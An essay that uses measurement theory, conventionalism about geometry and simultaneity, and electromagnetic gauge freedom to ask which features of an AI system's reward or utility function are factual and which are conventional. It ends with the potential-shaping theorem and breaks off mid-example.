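# Which parts of an AI system's objective are factual and which are merely conventional

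## Objectives, rewards and the question of convention

An AI system's objective is what it pursues, or what its designers trained it to pursue. Researchers usually write an objective as a function that assigns numbers, called a reward function if it assigns them to the steps the system takes and a utility function if it assigns them to outcomes. Two functions with quite different numbers can fit everything a system does, so someone who reads a figure off one of them may report it as a finding about the system when it came from the choice of function. Measurement theorists met the same problem long ago, and their usual example is the thermometer.

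### Twice as warm

When the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the reading doubles. A Fahrenheit thermometer, equally correct, goes from 50 to 68, which is only 1.36 times as high. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, does not correspond to an absence of temperature, so the ratio between two Celsius readings depends on an arbitrary choice.

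If the temperatures on three successive days are 10, 15 and 25 degrees Celsius, the second rise (10 degrees) is twice the first (5 degrees). In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50, 59 and 77, so the rises are 9 and 18, and the second is still twice the first. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Subtracting one temperature from another removes the 32, and dividing one difference by another cancels the 9/5.

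*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale. Applied to objectives, this test counts a claim as factual only if it stays true under every equally good description. A claim that is false under all of them is still meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the measurement theorist Roberts, whose claim to weigh more than the zoo's elephant is meaningful because it is false on every acceptable scale.

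We have to test whole statements, because no rule about permitted arithmetic is enough. The truth value of "the highs of Monday and Tuesday together exceed Wednesday's" can change with the temperature scale. "January's average high exceeded February's" also involves adding temperatures, but its truth value doesn't depend on the scale. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Classical mechanics, for instance, may also require that a meaningful statement hold for observers moving at different constant speeds.

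What counts as convention depends on what evidence one allows in judging whether alternatives are "equally good". Physicists eventually found a temperature scale whose zero is not arbitrary, the Kelvin scale, on which a claim that one thing is "twice as warm" as another is either true or false. On that scale, 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 percent warmer than 10. Suppes and Zinnes point out more generally that an experiment able to tell a right scale from a wrong one would narrow the class of admissible scales. Much of the disagreement about AI objectives is about what evidence to allow.

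### Rewards, returns and policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, which a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate.

The robot is in one of two states, the hall or the kitchen. In each state, it can either clean the room it is in or try to move to the other one. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Here, cleaning always leaves the robot where it is, and trying to move succeeds eight times in ten because the door sticks. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to the transition from state s to state s' by action a. In this example, the reward per step is 1 for cleaning the hall, 2 for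 cleaning the kitchen, which is dirtier, and 0 for trying to move. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

The return is the sum of rewards over a course of events, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, a robot that cleans the hall forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A robot already in the kitchen gets 20 by cleaning there. One that starts in the hall and keeps trying the door until it opens has an expected return of about 17.6, so trying the door is the better policy. With gamma at 0.5, staying in the hall yields 2 and trying the door about 1.8, so staying is better.

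Doubling every reward and adding 5 turns the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into 5, 7 and 9. With gamma back at 0.9, staying in the hall is worth 70 and trying the door about 85. The best policy is the same, so a robot that follows it behaves identically under either set of rewards. But a step of kitchen cleaning is worth twice as much as a step of hall cleaning under the original rewards, and not quite 1.3 times as much under the new ones. Adding 5 leaves the best policy unchanged only because this robot never finishes. If the task could end, with zero reward from then on, a bonus for every step would favour prolonging it. Other changes, such as potential shaping, can alter the rewards far more unevenly without changing the best policies.

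### Utility and its scale

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers (averages weighted by probability). In the sense used by the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever motivates the agent, including duty and terror, and not just pleasure or welfare. The utility function is also an idealisation. *Values*, a wiki entry on the theory of agents, notes that most things one might call agents will not have a genuine utility function inside them.

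At the start of the twentieth century the ordinalists, among them the economist Vilfredo Pareto, argued that nothing could make it correct to give an outcome a utility of 5. Their reasoning was that choices are the only secure evidence, and choices reveal only an order. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how to measure utilities from choices that involve risk, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. We can arbitrarily set the utility of milk at 0 and that of tea at 1, and the agent's preferences then determine the utilities of the other options. To find the utility of coffee, we offer the agent a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery between tea and milk, and vary the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery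 gives tea with probability 0.8, coffee must have utility 0.8, since that is the lottery's expected utility.

The method works only for preferences that meet certain conditions, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as five axioms:

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse.
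- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds.
- Reduction: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function ranks all the lotteries by expected utility. They also proved that if u is one such function, the others are exactly the functions a·u + b, where a and b are constants and a > 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the utility function as "unique up to positive affine transformation". Utility therefore has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

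Take u as above, and let v be 10u − 9. Milk, coffee and tea then have the values −9, −1 and 1.

| Statement | On u (0, 0.8, 1) | On v (−9, −1, 1) | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers tea to coffee | true | true | yes |
| The step from milk to coffee is four times the step from coffee to tea | true (0.8 against 0.2) | true (8 against 2) | yes |
| Coffee has four-fifths of the utility of tea | true | false | no |
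| Coffee has positive utility | true | false | no |

When adding a constant to utilities, it is easy to overlook an outcome that was implicitly assigned zero. Liron (2016), in *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a half chance of chocolate seems to be worth 4 and to beat certain vanilla. Adding 4 to both flavours seems to reverse the preference, because vanilla is now worth 7 and the half chance seems to be worth 6. But the other half of the gamble, no ice cream, is also an outcome, and its utility must rise from 0 to 4 too. The gamble is then worth 8 and still beats vanilla.

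The theorem also requires the agent to choose between lotteries. If we observe only choices between outcomes that are certain, any relabelling that keeps the order fits those choices equally well, so the table's statement about steps fails along with the last two. The ordinalists considered only choices of this kind, and they were right about them.

A return assigns a number to a whole course of events, so it can serve as a utility function, but only one that is a sum of step-by-step rewards. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of such a sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone may not be enough for a plain sum of rewards to express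 an agent's preferences. The preferences must also satisfy an axiom of additivity.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* also describes a trivial way to make the hypothesis true. For any deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with it and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. So we learn very little about a system from the fact that some reward function fits its behaviour.

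### Three things called "the objective"

People use "the AI's objective" to mean at least three different things, and a claim that is clearly true of one may be doubtful or false of another.

The training reward is the number that a training procedure uses to adjust the system. Designers choose it to encourage the behaviour they want, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. In a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over the next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. Training generates responses, scores them and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes this procedure and a variant in which training still runs although the reward no longer indicates whether a response is correct. Even a carefully chosen training reward is often a proxy. *When Errors Can Be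 Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the proxy from the "ground truth" reward, which would define the intended objective exactly but which designers often cannot write down.

A common proxy is a reward model, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as a model that imitates human evaluations. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit the model so that the first response's score minus the second's equals the log odds that a person will prefer the first. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, and somebody has to choose the zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets the zero so that demonstrations written by human labelers score 0 on average.

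Under the log-odds reading, the unit carries information about how reliably people choose one response over the other, since doubling every score would turn that 73 percent into 88. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) nevertheless rescaled its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, to keep the scale consistent across training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives engineers the routine advice that raw reward-model outputs have arbitrary scale and offset, and that subtracting the mean steadies training.

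The remaining sense is the attributed objective, which is what an observer takes the finished system to want. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and fitted utilities to the answers. They warn against conflating reward models with a language model's own values. They are right by definition, whether or not one accepts their results, because a reward model is separate software that scores the system's output. This does not settle whether training on a reward gives the system that reward as a goal.

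The disputes here concern different items. Two questions are mainly about training rewards and reward models: which reward functions are interchangeable, and whether their redundant parts begin to matter once the environment changes or someone combines two objectives. The question of what observations can reveal about an objective applies to both reward models and attributed objectives. Philosophers are discussing attributed objectives when they ask whether the line between beliefs and values is itself conventional, or whether one can speak of values without assuming some degree of rationality. Researchers also study attributed objectives when they examine a network's internals for evidence about what its behaviour leaves open, or ask whether a language model's preferences are stable enough to describe.

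### Three claims to test

Claims about the objectives attributed to an AI system come in three strengths: "it values X", "it values X more than Y", and "it values X twice as much as Y". For an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the second claim is factual as stated.

Saying that a system values X seems to require a zero point on the utility scale, since it suggests that X has positive utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a reading that needs no zero point, on which an agent desires X if X has higher utility for it than not-X. This is another comparison, so changing the scale doesn't affect it.

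"Twice as much" is not meaningful as a ratio of two utilities, just as 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero point of the scale is a convention. But a speaker may be comparing improvements on the present situation. If getting X would be twice as large an improvement as getting Y, the agent will be indifferent between Y for certain and a coin toss between X and the present situation, and that is a fact about its preferences on any scale. Or the speaker may mean an exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This means that the two quantities have equal utility, which also holds on any scale. It does not mean that a Japanese life has ten times the utility of an American one. The curves used for the estimate make utility grow with the logarithm of the number of lives, so even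 within one country ten lives do not in general have ten times the utility of one.

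## How philosophers and physicists separate convention from fact

Measurement theorists count a claim as factual if it stays true on every equally good scale, but they first have to decide which scales are equally good. This is easy for thermometers, but people have argued over it for a century or more in geometry, electromagnetism and the timing of distant events. Most of the tools for telling a convention from a fact come from those arguments.

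### Trading geometry against physics

Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), imagined a world inside a large sphere, hottest at the centre and at absolute zero on the surface. The absolute temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², where R is the sphere's radius. Every body, whatever its material, takes on the temperature of its surroundings at once and has a length proportional to that temperature. If the radius is 10 kilometres, a stick that is one metre long at the centre shrinks to 19 centimetres at a distance of 9 kilometres, and to 2 centimetres at 9.9 kilometres. The inhabitants shrink along with their sticks, so they don't notice the change. Their steps get shorter as they approach the surface, so they never reach it and take their world to be infinite. When they survey it with their sticks, the results fit the geometry of Nikolai Lobachevsky,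 in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

An outsider would say that this space is Euclidean and that bodies in it shrink, while the inhabitants would say that it is Lobachevskian and that bodies keep their size. Both accounts predict the same measurements.

Poincaré thought we were in the same position. Astronomers measure a star's parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. In Euclidean space the parallax of ever more distant stars falls towards zero. In Lobachevsky's geometry it stays above some minimum, and in Bernhard Riemann's it can be negative. But astronomers take the path of a light ray to be a straight line. Poincaré argued that if they found a negative parallax, they could either give up Euclidean geometry or keep it and conclude that light does not travel in exactly straight lines.

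Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* calls the axioms of geometry "definitions in disguise" and compares asking whether Euclidean geometry is true to asking whether the metric system is true. But Poincaré thought that some of the subject was factual. His example uses eight thin iron rods that meet at one end and a piece of wood with three ink spots on it. We can observe which tips and spots can touch at the same time without using any geometry. The pattern of contacts would reveal whether solid bodies move as Euclid's figures do or as Lobachevsky's do. Poincaré considered this a fact about the bodies, and he thought no experiment could tell us about space itself.

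Poincaré also predicted that everyone would rather change optics than give up Euclidean geometry. Physicists did the opposite when they accepted general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which uses a curved geometry. But Poincaré's argument that one can trade a change in geometry for a change in physical laws does not depend on his prediction. Einstein himself wrote in the 1921 lecture *Geometry and Experience* that experience tests only the sum of the geometry and the physical laws, so one can keep any geometry by adjusting the laws.

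### Coordinative definitions

Hans Reichenbach accepted the trade but put the convention in a different place. *The Philosophy of Space and Time*, which he published in German in 1928, rests on coordinative definitions, rules that tie a term in a theory to something physical. For example, "One metre is the length of this rod in Paris" fixes a unit.

We also need a rule for comparing lengths in different places. Suppose two rods match when they lie side by side, and we carry one to another town. We cannot check whether it still has the same length, because any rod we send to check it has made the same journey. So we adopt the convention that rods keep their length when moved. The claim that a table in Rome is as long as a table in Oslo is true or false only once we have adopted that convention.

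Heat makes a copper rod and a wooden rod expand by different amounts, so we can detect its influence by comparing them and correct for it. Reichenbach called a force universal if it affects all materials alike. Comparing rods cannot reveal such a force, and the encyclopedia entry *Reichenbach, Hans (1891–1953)* notes that the decision to exclude universal forces is itself a coordinative definition. Poincaré stipulated that the heat in his sphere is universal, and *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited* (2023) restates the argument that the geometry there remains underdetermined for this reason.

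Once we set universal forces to zero, we can determine the geometry of the world by measurement. Reichenbach held this view against Poincaré. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)* explains that, for Reichenbach, we compare the combination of physics, coordinative definitions and mathematics with observation, and that observation then favours a non-Euclidean geometry. This result holds only given the definitions, just as a temperature reading holds only given the scale.

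### Simultaneity at a distance

Suppose a flash of light leaves a clock at A at exactly noon, bounces off a mirror at B, and returns ten seconds later. Under Einstein's 1905 rule, the light reached the mirror when the clock at A read five seconds past noon, halfway between departure and return. The rule assumes that light travels at the same speed in both directions. To check that assumption, we would have to time the light one way, which requires synchronised clocks at A and B, and the rule was meant to synchronise those clocks.

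Reichenbach wrote the options as a formula. If the light leaves at t₁ and returns at t₂, we may take it to reach B at t₁ + ε(t₂ − t₁), where ε (epsilon) is any number between 0 and 1. Einstein's choice is ε = 1/2. With ε = 0.3, the light arrives three seconds past noon, so it travels out at 5/3 of its usual speed and back at 5/7, but its average speed for the round trip is unchanged.

According to Reichenbach and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, the only factual ground for saying that one event came before another is that the first could have influenced the second. Because nothing travels faster than light, nothing that happens at A during those ten seconds can affect the light's arrival at B or be affected by it. On their view, any of those moments may therefore count as simultaneous with the arrival.

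People have often proposed ways to measure the one-way speed of light and settle the matter. In one scheme, an explosion midway between A and B throws out two equal masses, which should arrive at the same time because momentum is conserved. Wesley Salmon argued that this scheme assumes what it should establish, because the usual law of momentum refers to one-way speeds. Another scheme carries a clock from A to B very slowly. John Winnie rewrote special relativity for arbitrary values of ε and showed that slow clocks and light signals agree whichever value one picks. Brian Ellis and Peter Bowman, who developed a version of the slow-clock method, still thought there were good physical reasons to prefer the standard rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity* gives a general method for rebutting all such schemes. Resetting the clocks to another ε and describing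 the same experiment again makes the laws look unfamiliar but changes no observation.

Malament (1977), in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*, took a different approach and accepted Grünbaum's own standard for the sake of argument. Grünbaum had said that a temporal relation is factual if and only if causal relations alone define it uniquely, and that simultaneity fails this test. Malament proved that it passes. Two events are causally connectible if light or a particle with mass could travel from one to the other, in either direction. Take this relation together with the path O of one observer who moves at constant velocity. Malament asked which relations could serve as "simultaneous for O", and imposed these conditions:

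- The relation is definable from causal connectibility and O. At the least, every transformation that preserves both of them must preserve the relation too.
- It is an equivalence relation, so if p is simultaneous with q and q with r, then p is simultaneous with r.
- It makes some event on O simultaneous with some event off O.
- It does not make all events simultaneous with each other.

Only the standard relation, with ε = 1/2, meets all of them.

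The light flash example shows why. Suppose ε = 0.3, so that the arrival at B is simultaneous with three seconds past noon at A. Reversing time about the halfway point preserves which events are causally connectible, because that relation doesn't depend on the direction of time, and it maps O onto itself. The reversal leaves the arrival at B where it was but moves the moment at A from three to seven seconds past noon. By the first condition, the arrival must be simultaneous with that moment too. The two moments at A are then simultaneous with each other, and by shifting and rescaling we can extend this to every pair of moments at A and then to all events. The reversal leaves only ε = 1/2 unchanged. Rotations about O rule out values of ε that vary with direction in space.

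Some philosophers, including Roberto Torretti and John Norton, took the theorem to refute the conventionalists' central claim. Others accepted the proof but questioned its assumptions. Sarkar and Stachel, in *Did Malament Prove the Non-Conventionality of Simultaneity in the Special Theory of Relativity?* (1999), objected that nothing in physics requires simultaneity to stay the same when time is reversed. Without that requirement, other relations also qualify, including one that counts events as simultaneous if a person at a given point sees them at the same moment. Einstein had considered this rule in 1905 and rejected it because it depends on where the observer stands. Domenico Giulini objected to the use of rescaling, which preserves causal connections but is not a physical symmetry. He still recovered the standard relation from other assumptions.

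Allen Janis and Grünbaum raised a different difficulty. The theorem yields one simultaneity relation for each observer, and observers in relative motion get different ones. People at A need not use the relation for their own state of motion. If they use a moving observer's relation instead, they get a nonstandard ε by their own clocks, so they can still choose ε by choosing an observer.

The result also depends on how many tools an observer may use to define simultaneity. Besnard's *Simultaneity in Minkowski spacetime* (2011) describes a range from Malament's uniqueness result, where an observer with very few tools can define only one simultaneity relation, to complete arbitrariness, where the full theory of relativity allows any time coordinate. Mamone Capria's *Simultaneity as an Invariant Equivalence Relation* (2012) goes further and denies that theorems about invariant relations bear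 at all on whether simultaneity is conventional.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we specify the context in which we are asking. Malament returned to the subject in *Classical General Relativity*, where he credits Howard Stein with the point that judgements of conventionality need a context. In 1905 Einstein had to propose a rule for simultaneity before there was a theory to deduce it from. Within the finished theory, that rule is the only reasonable candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the debate far from settled.

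### Quine and Putnam against the sorting of sentences

Reichenbach's method requires sorting sentences into definitions and factual claims. W. V. O. Quine denied that anyone could do this. Pierre Duhem had already stressed, as Stump (2024) recounts, that scientists have to choose how to interpret an experiment even after they have the result. If surveyors find a large triangle whose angles add up to less than 180 degrees, they may revise their geometry, their optics or the rule that rods keep their length. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that any sentence can be revised in this way, including those we call definitions.

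Quine agreed that people stipulate things, but held that stipulation is an event in a sentence's history rather than a lasting property of it. For example, physicists measured the speed of light in metres per second until 1983, when an international conference redefined the metre as the distance light travels in a certain fraction of a second. The sentence "The speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second" stayed the same, but since then it has been true by definition.

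Hilary Putnam objected that changing one convention complicates everything connected to it. Hooke's law says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it. If we measure length by some other geometry, the pull becomes a complicated function of the new "length", and that function, Putnam said, is just what everyone else means by length. So the alternative theory either has hopelessly complicated laws or is the old theory in new words. Grünbaum called the uninteresting freedom to change what words mean "trivial semantic conventionalism". Roberts (2025), in *The Conventionality of Geometry Is Merely Incomplete*, endorses the worry about redefinition but doubts that physics must be simple.

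Without appealing to simplicity, Weatherall and Manchak showed in *The Geometry of Conventionality* (2013) that a universal force can always compensate for a change of geometry in Newtonian gravitation, but not in relativity. In relativity, a force has to act at right angles (in the spacetime sense) to a body's velocity, and the field Reichenbach defined does not have the mathematical form that this requires. Weatherall and Manchak also proved that no other recipe always works. If we stretch the original geometry by a factor that varies from place to place, no force of the standard kind will keep freely falling bodies on their observed paths. *Conventionalism in general relativity?* (2026) emphasizes that the proof does not exclude every alternative geometry. The proof also assumes a certain meaning of "force", and Roberts acknowledges that relaxing it restores some freedom to choose a geometry.

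Conventionalism still has defenders. DiSalle, in *Conventionalism and Modern Physics*, points out that Poincaré and Reichenbach knew there could be good reasons to prefer one geometry, and were mainly trying to explain where geometrical postulates come from. Dürr and Read (2023), in *Reconsidering Conventionalism*, want to revive a limited form of the view, in which only the geometrical claims that physics leaves open are neither true nor false.

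Quine's objection is a good argument against sorting sentences into fact and convention one at a time. It doesn't rule out comparing whole theories by asking whether we can translate each into the other and which statements keep their truth value when we do. Nor does it rule out conditional claims of convention, such as "if we hold the rest of the theory fixed, we can choose this number". Putnam's objection shows that it is useful to ask anyone who offers an alternative description what else would have to change.

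Philosophers have disagreed about whether theories that make the same predictions can be genuine rivals. Pitts (2009), in *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection*, recounts that Reichenbach and Carnap thought they could not, because they took such theories to have the same meaning. Quine's later work and the revival of scientific realism made it respectable again to hold that only one of them is right. Someone who holds this view can accept that no observation distinguishes two descriptions and still deny that the difference between them is conventional.

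### Many potentials, one field

In electromagnetism physicists generally agree about which descriptions are equivalent, and so the argument there is about what to do with them. Electric and magnetic fields push charges around, and instruments can measure them. For calculations, physicists often use potentials instead: a number V at each point, the electric potential, and an arrow **A** at each point, the vector potential. The fields follow from the way these vary:

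**E** = −∇V − ∂**A**/∂t and **B** = ∇ × **A**.

The zero of voltage is a convention. A bird can sit safely on a high-voltage line because currents depend on differences in voltage. We can also add the gradient ∇χ of any smooth function χ of place and time to the vector potential **A**, and if we subtract the rate of change of χ from the electric potential V, the electric and magnetic fields stay exactly the same. Potential shaping changes a reward function in a similar way. For example, a uniform magnetic field of strength B along the z-axis has the vector potential (−By/2, Bx/2, 0), whose arrows circle the origin. It also has the potential (0, Bx, 0), whose arrows are all parallel to the y-axis. The two differ by the gradient of Bxy/2.

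Physicists call this gauge freedom, and Berghofer, François and colleagues (2021), in *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches*, report that physicists usually dismiss it. Eugene Wigner compared it to writing the position of a ghost into the equations and then noting that nothing changes when the ghost moves. Determinism is another reason not to take the potentials literally. We can let χ be zero until midnight and anything we like afterwards, so the laws and today's potentials don't determine tomorrow's potentials, although they do determine tomorrow's fields. If the potentials were real quantities, nature would be indeterministic in a way that no experiment could reveal.

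In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm described an experiment that gives a reason to keep the potentials as well as the fields. A beam of electrons splits in two, passes on either side of a long, thin coil, and comes together again on a screen, where the two halves form a pattern of light and dark stripes. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field inside it and almost none outside. The electrons stay outside the coil, yet the stripes shift when the current changes. Experiments have confirmed the effect, including one by Akira Tonomura's group in 1986 that used a superconductor to confine the magnetic field.

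The magnetic field is zero wherever the electrons go, but the vector potential is not. The shift depends on the sum of **A** along a closed loop around the coil, which equals the magnetic flux inside. A change of gauge adds ∇χ to **A** at every point of the loop, but these additions sum to zero because χ has the same value at the start and end. The sum around the loop is therefore a fact, even though the potential at any single point is still conventional. A description that included only the fields along the electrons' paths would omit this fact. One could explain the shift with fields alone by letting the flux inside the coil act on electrons that never touch it, but most physicists prefer influences that act locally.

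### Surplus structure: remove it or keep it

Philosophers use the term "surplus structure" for the part of a mathematical description that corresponds to nothing in the world. Berghofer and colleagues, who quote Michael Redhead's standard definition of the term, warn that the boundary between surplus and physical structure can move as physicists learn more. They still favour looking for formulations of particle physics that contain only gauge-invariant quantities, because reading the gauge-dependent ones literally may hinder the development of new theories.

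How much redundancy a theory has can depend on how it is formulated. Alexandru Proca's version of electromagnetism, in which the photon has mass, uses four fields and has no gauge freedom. Ernst Stueckelberg's version adds a fifth field and has gauge freedom. Pitts notes that the two predict the same observations and that gauge fixing, which means choosing one description by a stated rule, turns Stueckelberg's version back into Proca's. Most physicists regard them as one theory. So we cannot infer that a gauge symmetry is a deep feature of nature just because it appears in the equations.

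The simplest way to remove redundancy is to treat each class of equivalent potentials as a single item. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017) argue in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous* that this loses information about which functions χ lead from one potential to an equivalent one. They represent a theory as a category, a mathematical structure of objects (here, the theory's models) and arrows between them (here, the ways of turning one model into an equivalent one). They prove that a theory needs the arrows lost in the grouping to both cover a rich range of fields and build fields on large regions from fields on small ones.

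The ring around Aharonov and Bohm's coil illustrates the difficulty. We can cut it into two arcs that overlap at both ends. There is no magnetic field on either arc, so the potential on each is equivalent to zero, whatever the current in the coil. We can't infer anything about the stripes on the screen from these two facts alone. But if we also keep the functions χ₁ and χ₂ that connect the potential to zero on the two arcs, we can recover the sum around the loop. The functions differ by a constant in each overlap, and the difference between the two constants is that sum.

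Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, agree that one cannot simply delete the redundancy, but they deny that it is surplus structure in the usual philosophical sense. They give the example of using arrows to represent compass directions. If the arrows have no built-in lengths or angles, any arrow except zero can represent north, and any arrow not on the same line can represent east. If we build in lengths and angles, any arrow of length 1 can represent north, but then only two arrows can represent east. So the more structure the mathematics has, the less freedom we have in applying it. A theory that allows many equivalent descriptions of one situation has less structure than one that allows few, so anyone who wants to cut structure should welcome the redundancy.

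Weatherall earlier proposed that a theory has surplus structure if we can forget some of its structure without losing any empirical content. By this criterion, electromagnetism with potentials has surplus structure if we treat gauge-related potentials as different situations, but not if we treat them as the same situation, even though both versions keep every potential. I read the dispute as mostly about words, since both pairs of arguments favour keeping the potentials together with the transformations that relate them.

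Physicists also have practical reasons for keeping redundant quantities. Gomes (2021), in *Why gauge?*, argues that redundancy helps physicists build models and that they need gauge to couple subsystems to each other, which is close to Carlo Rovelli's defence of gauge-dependent quantities. Gomes also describes a choice of gauge that corresponds to a physically natural way of splitting the electric field, so the choice of a canonical representative need not be completely arbitrary.

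### Invariance, stipulation and elimination

Measurement theorists use the test of invariance for scales, but it can be extended to descriptions of any kind. Applying it requires a list of the transformations that turn one good description into another, which the test itself cannot provide. Including too many transformations makes us treat real differences as conventional, while including too few makes us mistake conventions for facts.

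We test whether a statement is a stipulation by asking whether it was true or false before anybody adopted a rule, and whether a different rule would have worked as well. The answer has to include whatever else would need to change to accommodate the different rule. Otherwise every statement would count as conventional, since any word could have meant something else.

The test of elimination is to rewrite the theory without the feature and see whether it still has the same observable consequences. We should apply the test to systems in combination as well as one at a time, because a quantity that makes no observable difference within each system may carry information about how the systems fit together.

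| Feature | Invariance | Stipulation | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero of the Celsius scale | varies | stipulated | dispensable |
| ε = 1/2 for a given observer | unique, if time reversal is on the list | stipulated, according to Reichenbach | dispensable, since other values give the same predictions |
| Vector potential at one point | varies | stipulated by the choice of gauge | dispensable, if the loop sums remain |
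| Sum of the vector potential around a loop | the same in every gauge | not stipulated | indispensable, unless the flux acts at a distance |

The tests give the same answer for the Celsius zero but different answers for ε. Two people who disagree about whether the standard rule for simultaneity is a fact or a convention may agree on all the physics and be applying different tests.

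## Only what all equivalent rewards share is factual

Physicists treat the value of the vector potential at a single point as conventional, and one can treat reward functions in the same way. On this view, a feature of a reward function is a fact about the system only if every equivalent reward function shares it. The other features are conventional, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

How plausible this is depends on what "equivalent" means. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can reach any of three states, A, B and C. One reward function ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The system goes to A under either one, so an observer who sees only that cannot tell which reward function it has. But if someone closes off A, the system goes to B under the first and to C under the second. The order of B and C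 is therefore a fact about the system even while A is open, because it determines what the system would do if A were closed.

A defender of the view should therefore count two reward functions as equivalent only if they make the same policies best in every environment, whatever its transition dynamics and starting state. If two reward functions pass this test, nothing the system does, or would do under any circumstances, can show that one of them is its true reward function. The defender will say that finding one of them stored in the system's memory would not help either, because swapping it for the other would leave the best policies unchanged. People who look for values in a system's inner workings reject this last step.

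The view concerns the objectives that people attribute to a system. The number that a training program gives the system on a given step is a fact about the program, even if other numbers would have worked equally well.

### The shaping theorem

A large family of reward functions passes the test. They come from adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number, its potential, to each state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which policies are best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and trace the informal idea to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on guiding animals towards complex behaviour.

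The proof is short, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set it out as a telescoping sum. Follow the system through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, which makes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) now appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens at every later state, and after T steps only the two ends are left:

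Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1.

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and Φ stays bounded, so the first term on the right disappears. The new return is the old one minus Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect where the system starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected return and preserves the entire ranking of policies.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant λ also preserves the ranking. Gleave and colleagues combine this scaling with shaping and call R and R′ equivalent if R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some positive λ and bounded Φ. This definition covers adding a constant to every reward, which is shaping with the same potential in every state. For instance, the 5 added to each of the cleaning robot's rewards comes from setting Φ = −50 in both rooms, since 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5.

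### Two paths to the same place

Suppose a system starts at a fork and gamma is 0.9. The left path gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. The right path gives 5 and then 0. Both lead to the same final state, where the system stays forever and gets no more reward. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the left and 5 on the right.

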